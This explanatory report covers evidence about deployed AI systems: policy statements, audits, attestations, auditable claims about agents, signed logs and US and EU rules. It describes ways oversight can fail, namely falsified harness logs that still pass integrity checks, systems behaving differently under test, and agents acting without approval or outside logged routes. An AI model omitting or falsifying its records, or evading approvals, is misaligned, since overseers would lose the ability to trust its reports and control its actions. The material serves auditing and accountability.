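# Evidence about deployed AI systems: policy statements, third-party assessments and verifiable attestations

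## The three kinds of evidence and who relies on them

Most AI systems in commercial use run on computers that their users never see. People who buy, insure or regulate such a system, or send it their data, cannot read its code or watch it work, so they judge it largely by evidence from the organisation that runs it. This evidence takes three forms. In policy statements, the organisation describes its own system and conduct. In assessments, an outside party examines the system or the organisation and reports its findings. Verifiable attestations are signed or mathematically provable statements that the reader can check without trusting the organisation. All three still require the reader to trust somebody, but they differ in who that is and in how the reader would find out that the trust was a mistake.

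A clinic might want an AI assistant to draft referral letters and answer patients' messages. The company selling the assistant promises that it keeps no patient data, that it runs a named model, and that a person approves everything before it goes out. The clinic's manager has to use a brochure, and perhaps a security report, to decide whether to buy it.

### Who controls which facts

Four parties matter here, and each controls different facts.

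| Party | In the clinic's purchase | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the named model | The weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds) and any later update to them |
| Deployer | The company selling the assistant | The system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tools the assistant can use, data retention, the approval step |
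| Assessor | An outside firm that examines the assistant or its seller | The tests it runs and the report it writes |
| Relying party | The clinic, and behind it the clinic's insurer and regulator | The decision to rely on the evidence, and on what conditions |

One company may be both developer and deployer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also count a company as a developer if it significantly extends someone else's model, for instance by training it further. They note that many companies only deploy what others built. The company selling to the clinic is probably one of these.

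That complicates the promise about patient data. If the assistant passes each message to the developer's servers, the seller can delete its own copies but cannot vouch for the developer's. The promise about the named model has the same problem, because a seller that reaches the model over a network has only the developer's word for which weights produced an answer. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a 2026 case for independent certification, argues that evaluators should examine deployed systems as well as models, because interfaces, company policies and real users shape what happens. The clinic could not learn from even an excellent audit of the model whether the seller had switched on the approval step.

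### What each kind of evidence asks the reader to take on faith

The brochure is a policy statement written by the deployer. To rely on it, the clinic must assume that the deployer is honest, understands its own system and will keep behaving as described. A policy statement depends almost entirely on such trust assumptions, which are things a relying party has to take on faith.

A deployer's self-assessment is still useful, because nobody outside has the deployer's access. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found internal evaluations more mature than independent ones at the time. NTIA nonetheless judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, since organisations may go easier on themselves than an outsider would. Forcing them to publish is an imperfect fix, because it can make the internal review less thorough. A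 false policy statement usually comes to light through something its author does not control, such as old patient messages in a data breach, a former employee's description of the backup system, or a letter on the clinic's own mail server that nobody approved. Until something like that happens, the clinic cannot tell whether a brochure is true.

An assessment shifts part of the trust to an outsider. Within assessments, Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. An assessor who searches the seller's servers for old patient messages is doing verification. One who measures how often the assistant gets a drug dose wrong is doing evaluation, even if the seller has made no claim about dosing errors.

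The clinic must now trust the assessor's competence and independence and, what is easier to overlook, that the seller showed the assessor the real system. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments of AI use only public information and publicly available products. When developers give more access, they do so under private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Outside assessors may have the credibility that company statements lack, but they often don't have enough of the inside access those statements draw on. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose grading audits by assurance level, meaning how much confidence the conclusions deserve. An assessment is discredited when a second assessor repeats the work and gets a different answer, when an incident occurs that the report had ruled out, or when it emerges that nobody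 ran the tests.

A verifiable attestation lets the clinic check a narrow set of facts without relying on the deployer's word. In a procedure called remote attestation, the seller's server might contain a processor that measures the software it starts and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The clinic's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value before it sends anything. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives almost this example, in which a healthcare system sends electronic records only to machines known to be in a good state.

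With an attestation, the clinic trusts the chip's manufacturer, the secrecy of the signing key and whoever supplied the expected value. Some failures show at once because the signature does not verify or the values do not match. Others may stay hidden for years, until somebody extracts a key from the hardware. Even a genuine attestation may only prove that a certain program started on the server. That program could be written to store every patient message, so somebody also has to have read it.

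### Two meanings of "attestation"

Accountants used the word "attestation" long before AI companies did, and they mean something else by it. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a standard of the US regulator that oversees auditors, uses the term for engagements in which a certified public accountant reports on subject matter, or on an assertion about it, that is another party's responsibility. No machine can check whether the accountant's conclusion is right, so the reader has to trust the accountant. This makes the report a third-party assessment, even though it is called an attestation.

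Attestations also differ in how much assurance they give, and a buyer can easily confuse them. Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) describes the main types. In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence for reasonable assurance and gives an opinion. A review involves less work and gives limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out specified steps and lists the findings, with no opinion or conclusion. Computer security is one subject accountants report on in this way, often against a set of criteria called SOC 2.

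The same article gives the example of a fictional day-care centre that advertises standards above the legal minimum. Customers and regulators ask for a report on whether the advertising is accurate. The centre's management lacks a reasonable basis for asserting that it is, which rules out both an assertion-based examination and a review, so the accountant supplies an agreed-upon procedures report. The centre could still truthfully tell parents that an accountant had performed an attestation engagement. A clinic that receives an "attestation report" from a software seller should therefore find out which type of engagement produced it.

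A digital signature alone does not make a statement a verifiable attestation in the machine-checkable sense. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that organisations sign the records of what their AI agents do. It adds that a signature shows that the signer committed to the record's accuracy, which is useful in a dispute, but does not prove that the action happened. If the seller signs a file stating that it deletes patient data, the clinic has a policy statement that the seller cannot later deny making, but not a verifiable attestation of deletion.

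### Identity, process and behaviour

The clinic's questions also differ in subject. Some concern identity (which model and code are running), some concern process (what the system logs or retains and what a person has to approve), and the rest concern behaviour (how the system acts on inputs that nobody has tried yet). The seller's promise about the named model is an identity claim, and its other two promises are process claims. The seller has promised nothing about behaviour, which matters more than the model's identity to a patient who receives dangerous advice.

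Identity is the easiest to check, because it only requires a comparison. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines six claims that operators commonly make about AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer). To check that the running agent is the documented one, the paper proposes matching identifiers in the record of an actual run against the versions in force. The identifiers cover the model, the definitions of its tools, and controls such as the approval gate. Checking more than the model is sensible, because the same model with a new tool can do things that the old system could not.

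Process claims depend on records, so their credibility depends on who writes those records. To check whether a person approves every outgoing message, Zhao and colleagues would look for a permission that a user approved and a separate authorisation server issued, covering that particular message and valid when the agent sent it. The agent's own note that somebody clicked "confirm" is weaker evidence, because the agent wrote it. Even the server's record doesn't show what the approver understood, and a doctor clicking through a long queue of letters may have understood very little. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) restates Zhao and colleagues' further point that when the audited party is the only one keeping a record, the record can't prove its own completeness. The seller's deletion log therefore cannot prove the promise to keep no patient data, because it covers only the copies that the seller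 knew about and chose to list.

Claims about behaviour are harder to support than either of the others, mainly because they cover situations that nobody has observed. An assessor can try thousands of patient messages, and the next real one may still be unlike all of them. Reid and colleagues point out that one example is enough to show that a system can do something, but showing that it cannot would take exhaustive testing, possibly of a system that acts differently under test. They are discussing unfamiliar agents on the open internet, whose owners may have reasons to hide what the agents can do. The clinic's seller is a less hostile case, but the same difficulty applies.

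Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of rivals and six months later faces dozens, with different strategies. Sometimes the system itself changes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would tie every evaluation to a defined service and require a new review whenever the deployer moves to an updated model. A clinic that knows which system it is using can check whether an old test was run on that system, but it cannot predict from this how the system will answer future patients.

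A relying party that cannot judge a system in general can sometimes partly compensate by judging each output, as a programmer does by running tests on code that an AI wrote. A doctor who reads every letter before approving it gets much the same protection. If doctors do read every letter, the approval step may be more useful to the clinic than any certificate about the model.

### From verifiable claims to certificates for agents

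Much of this thinking goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 59 authors that grew out of an April 2019 workshop. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. The report drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, laws and institutions around it rather than its publicity about safety. It asked developers to make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can help people judge how likely they are to be true.

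Its proposals covered institutions, software and hardware. Institutional mechanisms, such as third-party auditing and rewards for finding flaws, influence people's incentives and make their conduct more visible. Software mechanisms include audit trails and tools for interpreting what a model does. The hardware proposals included security features for AI chips, which attestation can rely on. The definition of a verifiable claim was deliberately loose because mathematical certainty was not expected for most claims, and the paper acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Its examples vary widely in how testable they are. An auditor could test a promise to follow a stated data protocol, but it is hard to imagine anyone falsifying a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests."

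That report dealt mostly with developers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) focused on individual agents in use. It proposed certificates for agent instances, modelled on those that identify a website's owner to a browser. An instance is one running copy of an agent with its own user, tools and memory, and anyone dealing with it could look at its certificate first. A user, a deployer or an outside auditor might make the claims in the certificate, and the reader would need to check that the claims are true and that the certificate belongs to that agent. Somebody must also be able to revoke the certificate, since a claim about future behaviour can go out of date the longer the agent runs.

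Their example claims vary in difficulty in the same way as the clinic's questions. The tools an agent can use and the autonomy its owner has authorised are matters of configuration, while its capabilities after users have modified it are a matter of behaviour. Certifying those capabilities would probably require analysing a log of what the agent has done, and how to do that without invading its user's privacy is still an open problem.

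Chan and colleagues therefore warn that a certificate should, at a minimum, contain only claims about what can feasibly be known, given the state of the science. For example, it may not be feasible to know whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. A certificate that covers this anyway could give readers false security and may leave them worse off than having no certificate. They cite the company TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without carrying out any checks, according to research from 2014. A 2009 study had found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. The likely reason is adverse selection, since a seal that is easy to get is most valuable to sites that would struggle to earn trust any other way.

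## Stating a claim so that it can be checked

If the seller tells the clinic "our agent is safe", the clinic cannot check the claim, because it does not specify which harms count, which version of the agent it covers or over what period. More logs would not help, because nobody has decided what in them would show that the claim is false.

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies four things:

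- the policy that the agent should follow, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that the check requires, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which fixes in advance which findings lead to which verdict

This approach is adapted from accountancy. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements, an accountant asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Naming who wrote the evidence matters more with AI agents than in most audits, because the agent often writes the log of its own actions. Setting the decision rule early stops the deployer from excluding a type of email after finding one that contradicts the claim.

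For a claim that every action of some kind met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one authenticated action within the claim's scope broke the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as an approval that nobody gave, the record that should hold the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every one of those actions conforms.
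- **Undecidable:** neither of the above holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Undecidable verdicts are common even when logs are plentiful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), whose framework Zhao and colleagues extend from single actions to whole claims, proves that nobody can decide from a log whether an agent complied with a policy if a field the policy depends on is missing from every relevant entry. This holds however many other events the log contains. For example, a log might record every database call but omit the queries and the data returned. An auditor could then count the calls but not tell whether the agent had looked up anything forbidden.

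### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues work through a teaching example with records they wrote themselves, without running an agent. In it, a firm has a document agent that can read one client folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm says "a person approves every external email."

The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to be covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does), and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent.

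Customers can learn from the rewritten claim even before anyone checks a log. It does not cover emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer who had assumed that someone read each message would see that this was wrong.

Three different systems keep records relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs the deliveries. What the auditor can conclude depends on which of these records survive and whether they agree.

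In **State A**, the auditor sees only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and permission to email any domain. The settings show what the agent could do but contain no emails, so the auditor can't tell whether the March claim is true. The clinic would have the same problem if it had only a screenshot of the approval setting.

**In State B, three records match.** The authorisation server logged at 10:02:11 that a user approved a grant for a particular recipient and file. The agent's log cites that grant for email tx-19. At 10:02:15 the gateway logged delivery to the same recipient, with a matching hash that it computed itself. This email met P-7, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March.

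**State C: a confirmation without a grant.** Email tx-23 went to a press address outside the firm. The agent's log shows that somebody clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but it lists no grant. The server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant that covers the email. The email therefore violated P-7 and contradicts the March claim. The user may well have meant to send it, but that makes no difference under P-7. A draft internet standard on agent identity likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

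In **State D**, a field is missing. The agent's entry for email tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other logs. The server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The verdict for this email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

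In **State E**, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra one by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Until another record shows who sent that email, the verdict for it is undecidable.

### Why one exception outweighs thousands of clean entries

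Email tx-23 disproves the claim for the whole month because a single violation is enough, whereas tx-19 shows only that one email complied. Even if an auditor matched 4,999 emails to valid grants, the 5,000th could still be a violation, and the auditor may have no way of knowing that 5,000 were sent.

Zhao and colleagues prove this with a model in which the audited party may leave actions out of its own records but never invents any, and independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with grants. In a second case, it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both cases, so any rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable". Adding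 a thousand emails with grants to both cases would not change the verdict, because the two logs would still match.

Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. One authenticated email and a complete grant log with no grant for that email are enough, because the claim is false in every history consistent with those records.

The weak point is the assumption that the independent writers are accurate and outside the audited party's control. In the example, they are the firm's own identity and IT teams. The firm's management may accept them, but an outsider who doubts the whole company has less reason to. The clinic can do better if the assistant sends its letters through the clinic's own mail server, because the clinic then holds a delivery log that the seller cannot edit. The clinic could ask the seller to claim that every letter the assistant's account sent through that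 server in March matches an approval of that exact text in the clinic's own login system.

### What agents add to an ordinary audit

Auditors have long tested whether a company's records are complete and whether somebody authorised each payment. Zhao and colleagues argue that agents make these tests harder to pass, and state three conditions the evidence must meet.

First, the agent's actions need to appear in a record that the agent does not write. A financial auditor can trace a supplier's confirmation back to the company's books, but an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log. A gateway provides a separate record if every action has to pass through it. The auditor should compare the two logs in both directions. An email that appears only in the gateway's log points to an omission from the agent's log, and one that appears only in the agent's log may never have been sent.

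Authorisation also has to be tied to each action's arguments, such as the recipient and the file. If a user agrees to send "the summary" and the agent attaches the whole client folder, a record showing only that the user agreed will not reveal the difference. Someone other than the agent also has to record the approval, much as companies have one person approve a payment and another make it.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring checkable claims before an agent can act. To prescribe a controlled drug, for example, an agent would first receive a random identifier for that request. It would then collect signed statements from the patient records system, a drug-interaction service and the licence register, each quoting that identifier. A central hub would reject any statement that had expired or belonged to another request, so the agent could not reuse an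 earlier clearance. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true, and that the scheme covers only actions that someone has designated as high-risk.

Zhao and colleagues argue that requiring a separate approval for every action may encourage people to click through whatever the machine proposes, and that an auditor can still check an approval covering a defined batch. That is a reasonable defence of batch approvals as records, although they are even weaker evidence than separate approvals that anyone opened each document.

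The remaining condition is completeness, which is different from integrity. Sellers of AI agents are especially likely to blur the two, because the technology for integrity is mature and sounds reassuring.

### What a signed log proves

A log has integrity here if nobody has altered its entries. Nian and colleagues grade the protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a change to an old entry breaks the links after it. Whoever controls the log could still rebuild the whole chain, so an outside party should hold a checkpoint, such as a copy of a recent hash. A digital signature ties the entries to the holder of a key.

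All of this protects the entries that exist. If the agent never logged an email, the signatures and the chain will still verify.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* using harnesses, the programs that call tools for a model and record what happened. They added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding harness called aider, then made aider write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but a ledger outside the harness, which recorded the traffic between harness and model, exposed all 28 falsehoods.

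Records can also have gaps without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, unmodified SWE-agent omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although every entry in those records was true. Dai and colleagues found misleading records in only 33 of 365 unaltered cases, nearly all from SWE-agent, but readers could not tell from a record whether it was one of them.

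Reading more carefully helps little. When the researchers made one careful change to each of 115 records, one AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human annotators caught 37% by majority vote. Mechanical comparison with the outside ledger worked far better. Under rules fixed before the records existed, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

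The experiments covered only five harnesses and tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so longer and messier deployments may be harder to reconcile. The ledger also depends on an honest operator, because a deployer that controls both accounts could falsify both. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues checked the ledger against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and the two matched exactly. A deployer that uses a provider's model over a network may therefore already have an independent record to check its ledger against.

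For the clinic, using the developer's copies as a second record raises a privacy problem, because they would contain patients' messages. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. Hashes of the letters might be enough to check approvals.

Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A buyer who is told that a system has "tamper-proof logs" should ask what besides the agent records the same events.

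### Runtime receipts

Some designs produce a signed receipt for each action, either instead of one long log or alongside it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents while they run, says each receipt must include the tool and its parameters, the identities of the user and the agent, the decision to allow or deny the action, any approval, the outcome, and a signature that a reader can check offline. A receipt like this might have supplied the missing fields that made email tx-31 undecidable.

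A valid receipt commits its signer to the contents but, like any signed record, does not prove that the action happened as described. A folder of valid receipts also does not prove that every action has a receipt.

How much a signed receipt proves depends largely on who holds the signing key. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares seven receipt schemes and finds that most leave signing to the agent, its platform or a gateway that the deployer controls. In Figuera's alternative, Sello, the service called by the agent signs the receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it to a public log. A dishonest deployer could not forge such a receipt without the service's key or cooperation.

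Sello cannot show that a set of receipts is complete, as Figuera acknowledges. An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, so its owner cannot distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. Even when receipts exist, a log operator could return ten out of twenty, and all ten would pass every cryptographic check. The owner could guard against this by downloading the entire log or querying several independent logs, but either would take more resources.

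The computing time required is small. Creating a Sello receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an agent's actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records of them. The harder problem is that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

### The logging duty in EU law

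A deployer may say that its logs comply, or will comply, with the EU AI Act. Under *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It does not specify who should write the records or which records would settle a particular claim, so a system could satisfy Article 12 even if its logs can't settle the March claim.

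The duty is also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts it on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether a particular agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it.

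Technical standards may eventually add detail. The May 2026 draft of the European logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which is more than a signature can establish. But it defines traceability for Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system functioned from logs the system itself generates, so the record again depends on a single writer. An individual proposal submitted to the IETF goes further and asks for evidence that reveals omissions and that outsiders can verify without the deployer's cooperation. Neither is a finished standard. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline records that by October 2026 only one of the European standards that give a presumption of compliance with the Act had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

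### Six common claims

The table lists all six claims that Zhao and colleagues examine. Some questions remain open even with all the evidence in the middle column.

| Claim as stated | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the run record for the model, tool definitions and system controls match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
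| "Every external action is logged." | The agent's log, including each action's arguments, matches in both directions an independent record that every relevant action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | For each transmission, a user-approved grant from the authorisation server that covers its arguments and was valid when it ran | What the approver understood; who is legally responsible |
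| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text and version in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hash chain match keys and a checkpoint that another party holds; a record that the agent does not write confirms completeness | Whether the log really is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
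| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The name and version of the tested object; results for each data source beside a trivial baseline; a repeat run with the same software versions | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment or data source |

The last claim concerns agents with more permissions than their tasks need. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with CatchBench, their own benchmark. A set of five detection rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, only slightly above the 0.601 scored by a rule that flagged every agent. The detection rules' score also ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on where the test data came from. On one source, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored a perfect 1, a result that reflects how the dataset was built more than how well the rule detects excess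 permissions.

### Where the method stops

Zhao and colleagues leave out sampling, materiality (how large a deviation must be before it matters) and the auditor's independence, all of which a professional audit would address. As a result, one unapproved email contradicts the March claim as firmly as a thousand would, and an auditor who checks only a sample cannot return "supported". This strictness may be appropriate for confidential patient data, but a buyer comparing two sellers would also want to know how many exceptions each had and how serious they were. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the method. They suggest doing so by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

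A deployer can also make a claim auditable by making it too narrow to be useful. The March claim does not cover emails without attachments, so an agent could paste a confidential document into the body of a message without violating P-7. Even after a supported verdict, the reader has to judge whether the policy addresses the original question.

Many claims about behaviour can't be settled by a decision rule. If the seller claims that its assistant never gives dangerous medical advice, somebody would still have to decide which advice was dangerous, even with a perfect log of every message. The seller could instead claim that two named doctors read every message from March and found no dosing errors. An auditor could check this claim, but it depends on the doctors' judgement and covers only the messages they read.

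## Reading a policy statement

Checking a claim like the one about the March emails requires a written policy to compare it with, usually one written by the deployer or the developer. The seller may give the clinic several such documents. They look similar but bind different parties, and some contain no commitments to the clinic.

### What each document commits its author to

| Document | Usual author | What the author commits to |
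|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Developer or deployer | Usually nothing about how the system behaves; it lists what customers may not do with it |
| Privacy policy | Each company that handles the data | What the company collects, keeps, shares and deletes |
| Behaviour specification | Developer | How the developer intends the model to behave, including when instructions conflict |
| System card | Developer | Nothing about the future; it reports tests of one model around its release |
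| Safety framework | Large developers | How the company will assess and limit catastrophic risks |

Usage policies are the easiest to misread. "The service must not be used to give medical advice without professional review" is a rule for a clinic using the service, though it sounds like a description of a cautious assistant. If the assistant gives such advice, the clinic may be in breach. Aithos Foundation's *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) compared the policies of the companies whose models it tested. Only OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution contained real commitments about what the model itself would do.

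Both are behaviour specifications written by developers. Chan suggests in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that deployers might write their own, which could be more useful than the developer's. A company that serves everybody is unlikely to specify how its model should answer a question about children's drug doses, but one that sells only to clinics has the expertise to do so and customers with a reason to ask for it.

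Safety frameworks cover much larger harms than errors in referral letters, so a developer's framework may not cover the errors that concern the clinic. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

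### How to read a sentence in one

Suppose the seller's privacy policy contains the sentence "We aim to delete customer content promptly after processing."

Reading a policy statement starts with the verb, which determines how much the company has promised. A company that says it "will" delete messages breaks its word if a single message survives, but one that "aims to" delete them only has to try. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a method for testing models against any written rulebook, sorts obligations in this way, treating a rule that contains "must", "shall" or "may not" as a hard constraint and one that contains "should" as a soft one.

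The next thing to check is the sentence's scope. "Customer content" might not include backups, error logs or the model developer's copies, and "after processing" leaves the end of processing undefined. The clinic should ask the seller to list what the sentence excludes, since sellers rarely volunteer this.

The reader should also check the statement's version and date against the model in use. Rhodes and Singer tested a version of GPT-4o against a Model Spec dated December 2025, sixteen months after that version's release. If a model breaks a rule written after its release, that is evidence about the model's behaviour but poor evidence that the developer broke a promise.

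The seller can usually edit a policy statement on its own website at any time, and readers may not find out. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* listed as a gap that Anthropic had made no public commitment to share updates to its constitution.

Last, the reader should look for the consequences if the provider breaches the policy. Many policies specify none, so the customer has only the remedies available under the contract and general law.

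After these questions, the clinic might ask for a commitment like this instead: "The seller will delete every patient message, including copies in logs and backups, within 30 days of receiving it. It will hold the model's developer to the same limit and give 60 days' notice of any change. If it fails to do so, the clinic may end the contract and recover its costs." This is much closer to an auditable claim, and the clinic also learns something useful if the seller is reluctant to sign it.

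### Why publication alone proves little

A dishonest deployer can publish the same policy statement as easily as an honest one. Suppose 100 sellers all say on their websites that they delete patient data, and 80 of them do. A clinic that insists on seeing the statement has an 80% chance of picking a seller that deletes the data, the same as if it picked at random.

Now suppose the clinic asks for the same sentence in a contract that imposes heavy damages if the sentence is false. All 80 honest sellers sign, but 15 of the other 20 decline because they expect to be caught and couldn't afford the damages. The chance that a seller who signs is honest rises to 80 in 85, or about 94%.

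Economists call statements that cost nothing to make "cheap talk". Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has little to gain by lying. The clinic can probably believe the seller's list of languages the assistant supports, because it would discover a false one within a day. A claim that the seller deletes data is harder to believe, since keeping the data may be valuable to the seller and the clinic may never find out.

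A rough test is to multiply what a liar would lose if caught by the chance of being caught, then compare the result with what the lie is worth. A $1 million penalty with a one-in-twenty chance of detection deters only lies worth less than $50,000. Anything that makes detection more likely, such as a right to inspect servers or protection for employees who report violations, strengthens the deterrent even if the penalty stays the same.

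### What raises the cost of a false statement

The contract is the clinic's most direct tool. The clinic can attach a dated copy of the policy, so that later edits to the website don't affect the agreement, and add a right to inspect. It should also check for two common clauses that undermine these protections. Under one, the contract replaces all earlier statements, which may cancel everything in the brochure. The other caps the seller's liability, sometimes at a few months' fees. Even if the promise is well drafted, the clinic will recover little from a seller that has no money to pay damages.

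Under consumer-protection law, state officials can sue over false claims on the public's behalf, even without a contract. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reported in June that the Florida Department of Legal Affairs had sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew of ChatGPT's dangers, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability would penalize the person who approves a false statement, whereas a fine on the company may not affect them.

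SB 53 goes further, but it applies in full only to the few companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework and "implement" and "comply with" it, so a company that violates its own framework breaks the law. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue. According to an official analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

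For a company with billions in revenue, $1 million is a small sum. The provisions on detection may matter more. A developer must not retaliate against employees who handle critical safety risks and report violations to the Attorney General. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the kind of material removed. It must also keep the original for five years, which would help an investigator.

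New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes nearly the same duties as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, while New York's amending bill, the State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Private parties cannot sue under the Act.

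Both laws let developers choose most of what they promise. A detailed framework gives a company more ways to break the law than a vague one, so the penalties may push companies towards vagueness. Chan raises the same worry about behaviour specifications, because developers under pressure to demonstrate adherence could describe vaguely, or drop, the behaviours that are hardest to achieve. Neither law requires an outside audit, though Illinois's SB 315 will. Neither is likely to cover the company selling to the clinic, which has probably never trained a large model.

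### Alleged breaches in 2026

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned the scope of a developer's safety commitments. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, in models with high cybersecurity risk. The new model had reached the high-risk threshold, and the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before release.

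OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report released with the model, which gave a narrower reading of when the extra safeguards were necessary. OpenAI may well have always intended that reading, but an outsider can't tell, because the company explained the rule in the same document that announced the release. Clearer wording in the framework would have settled the dispute one way or the other.

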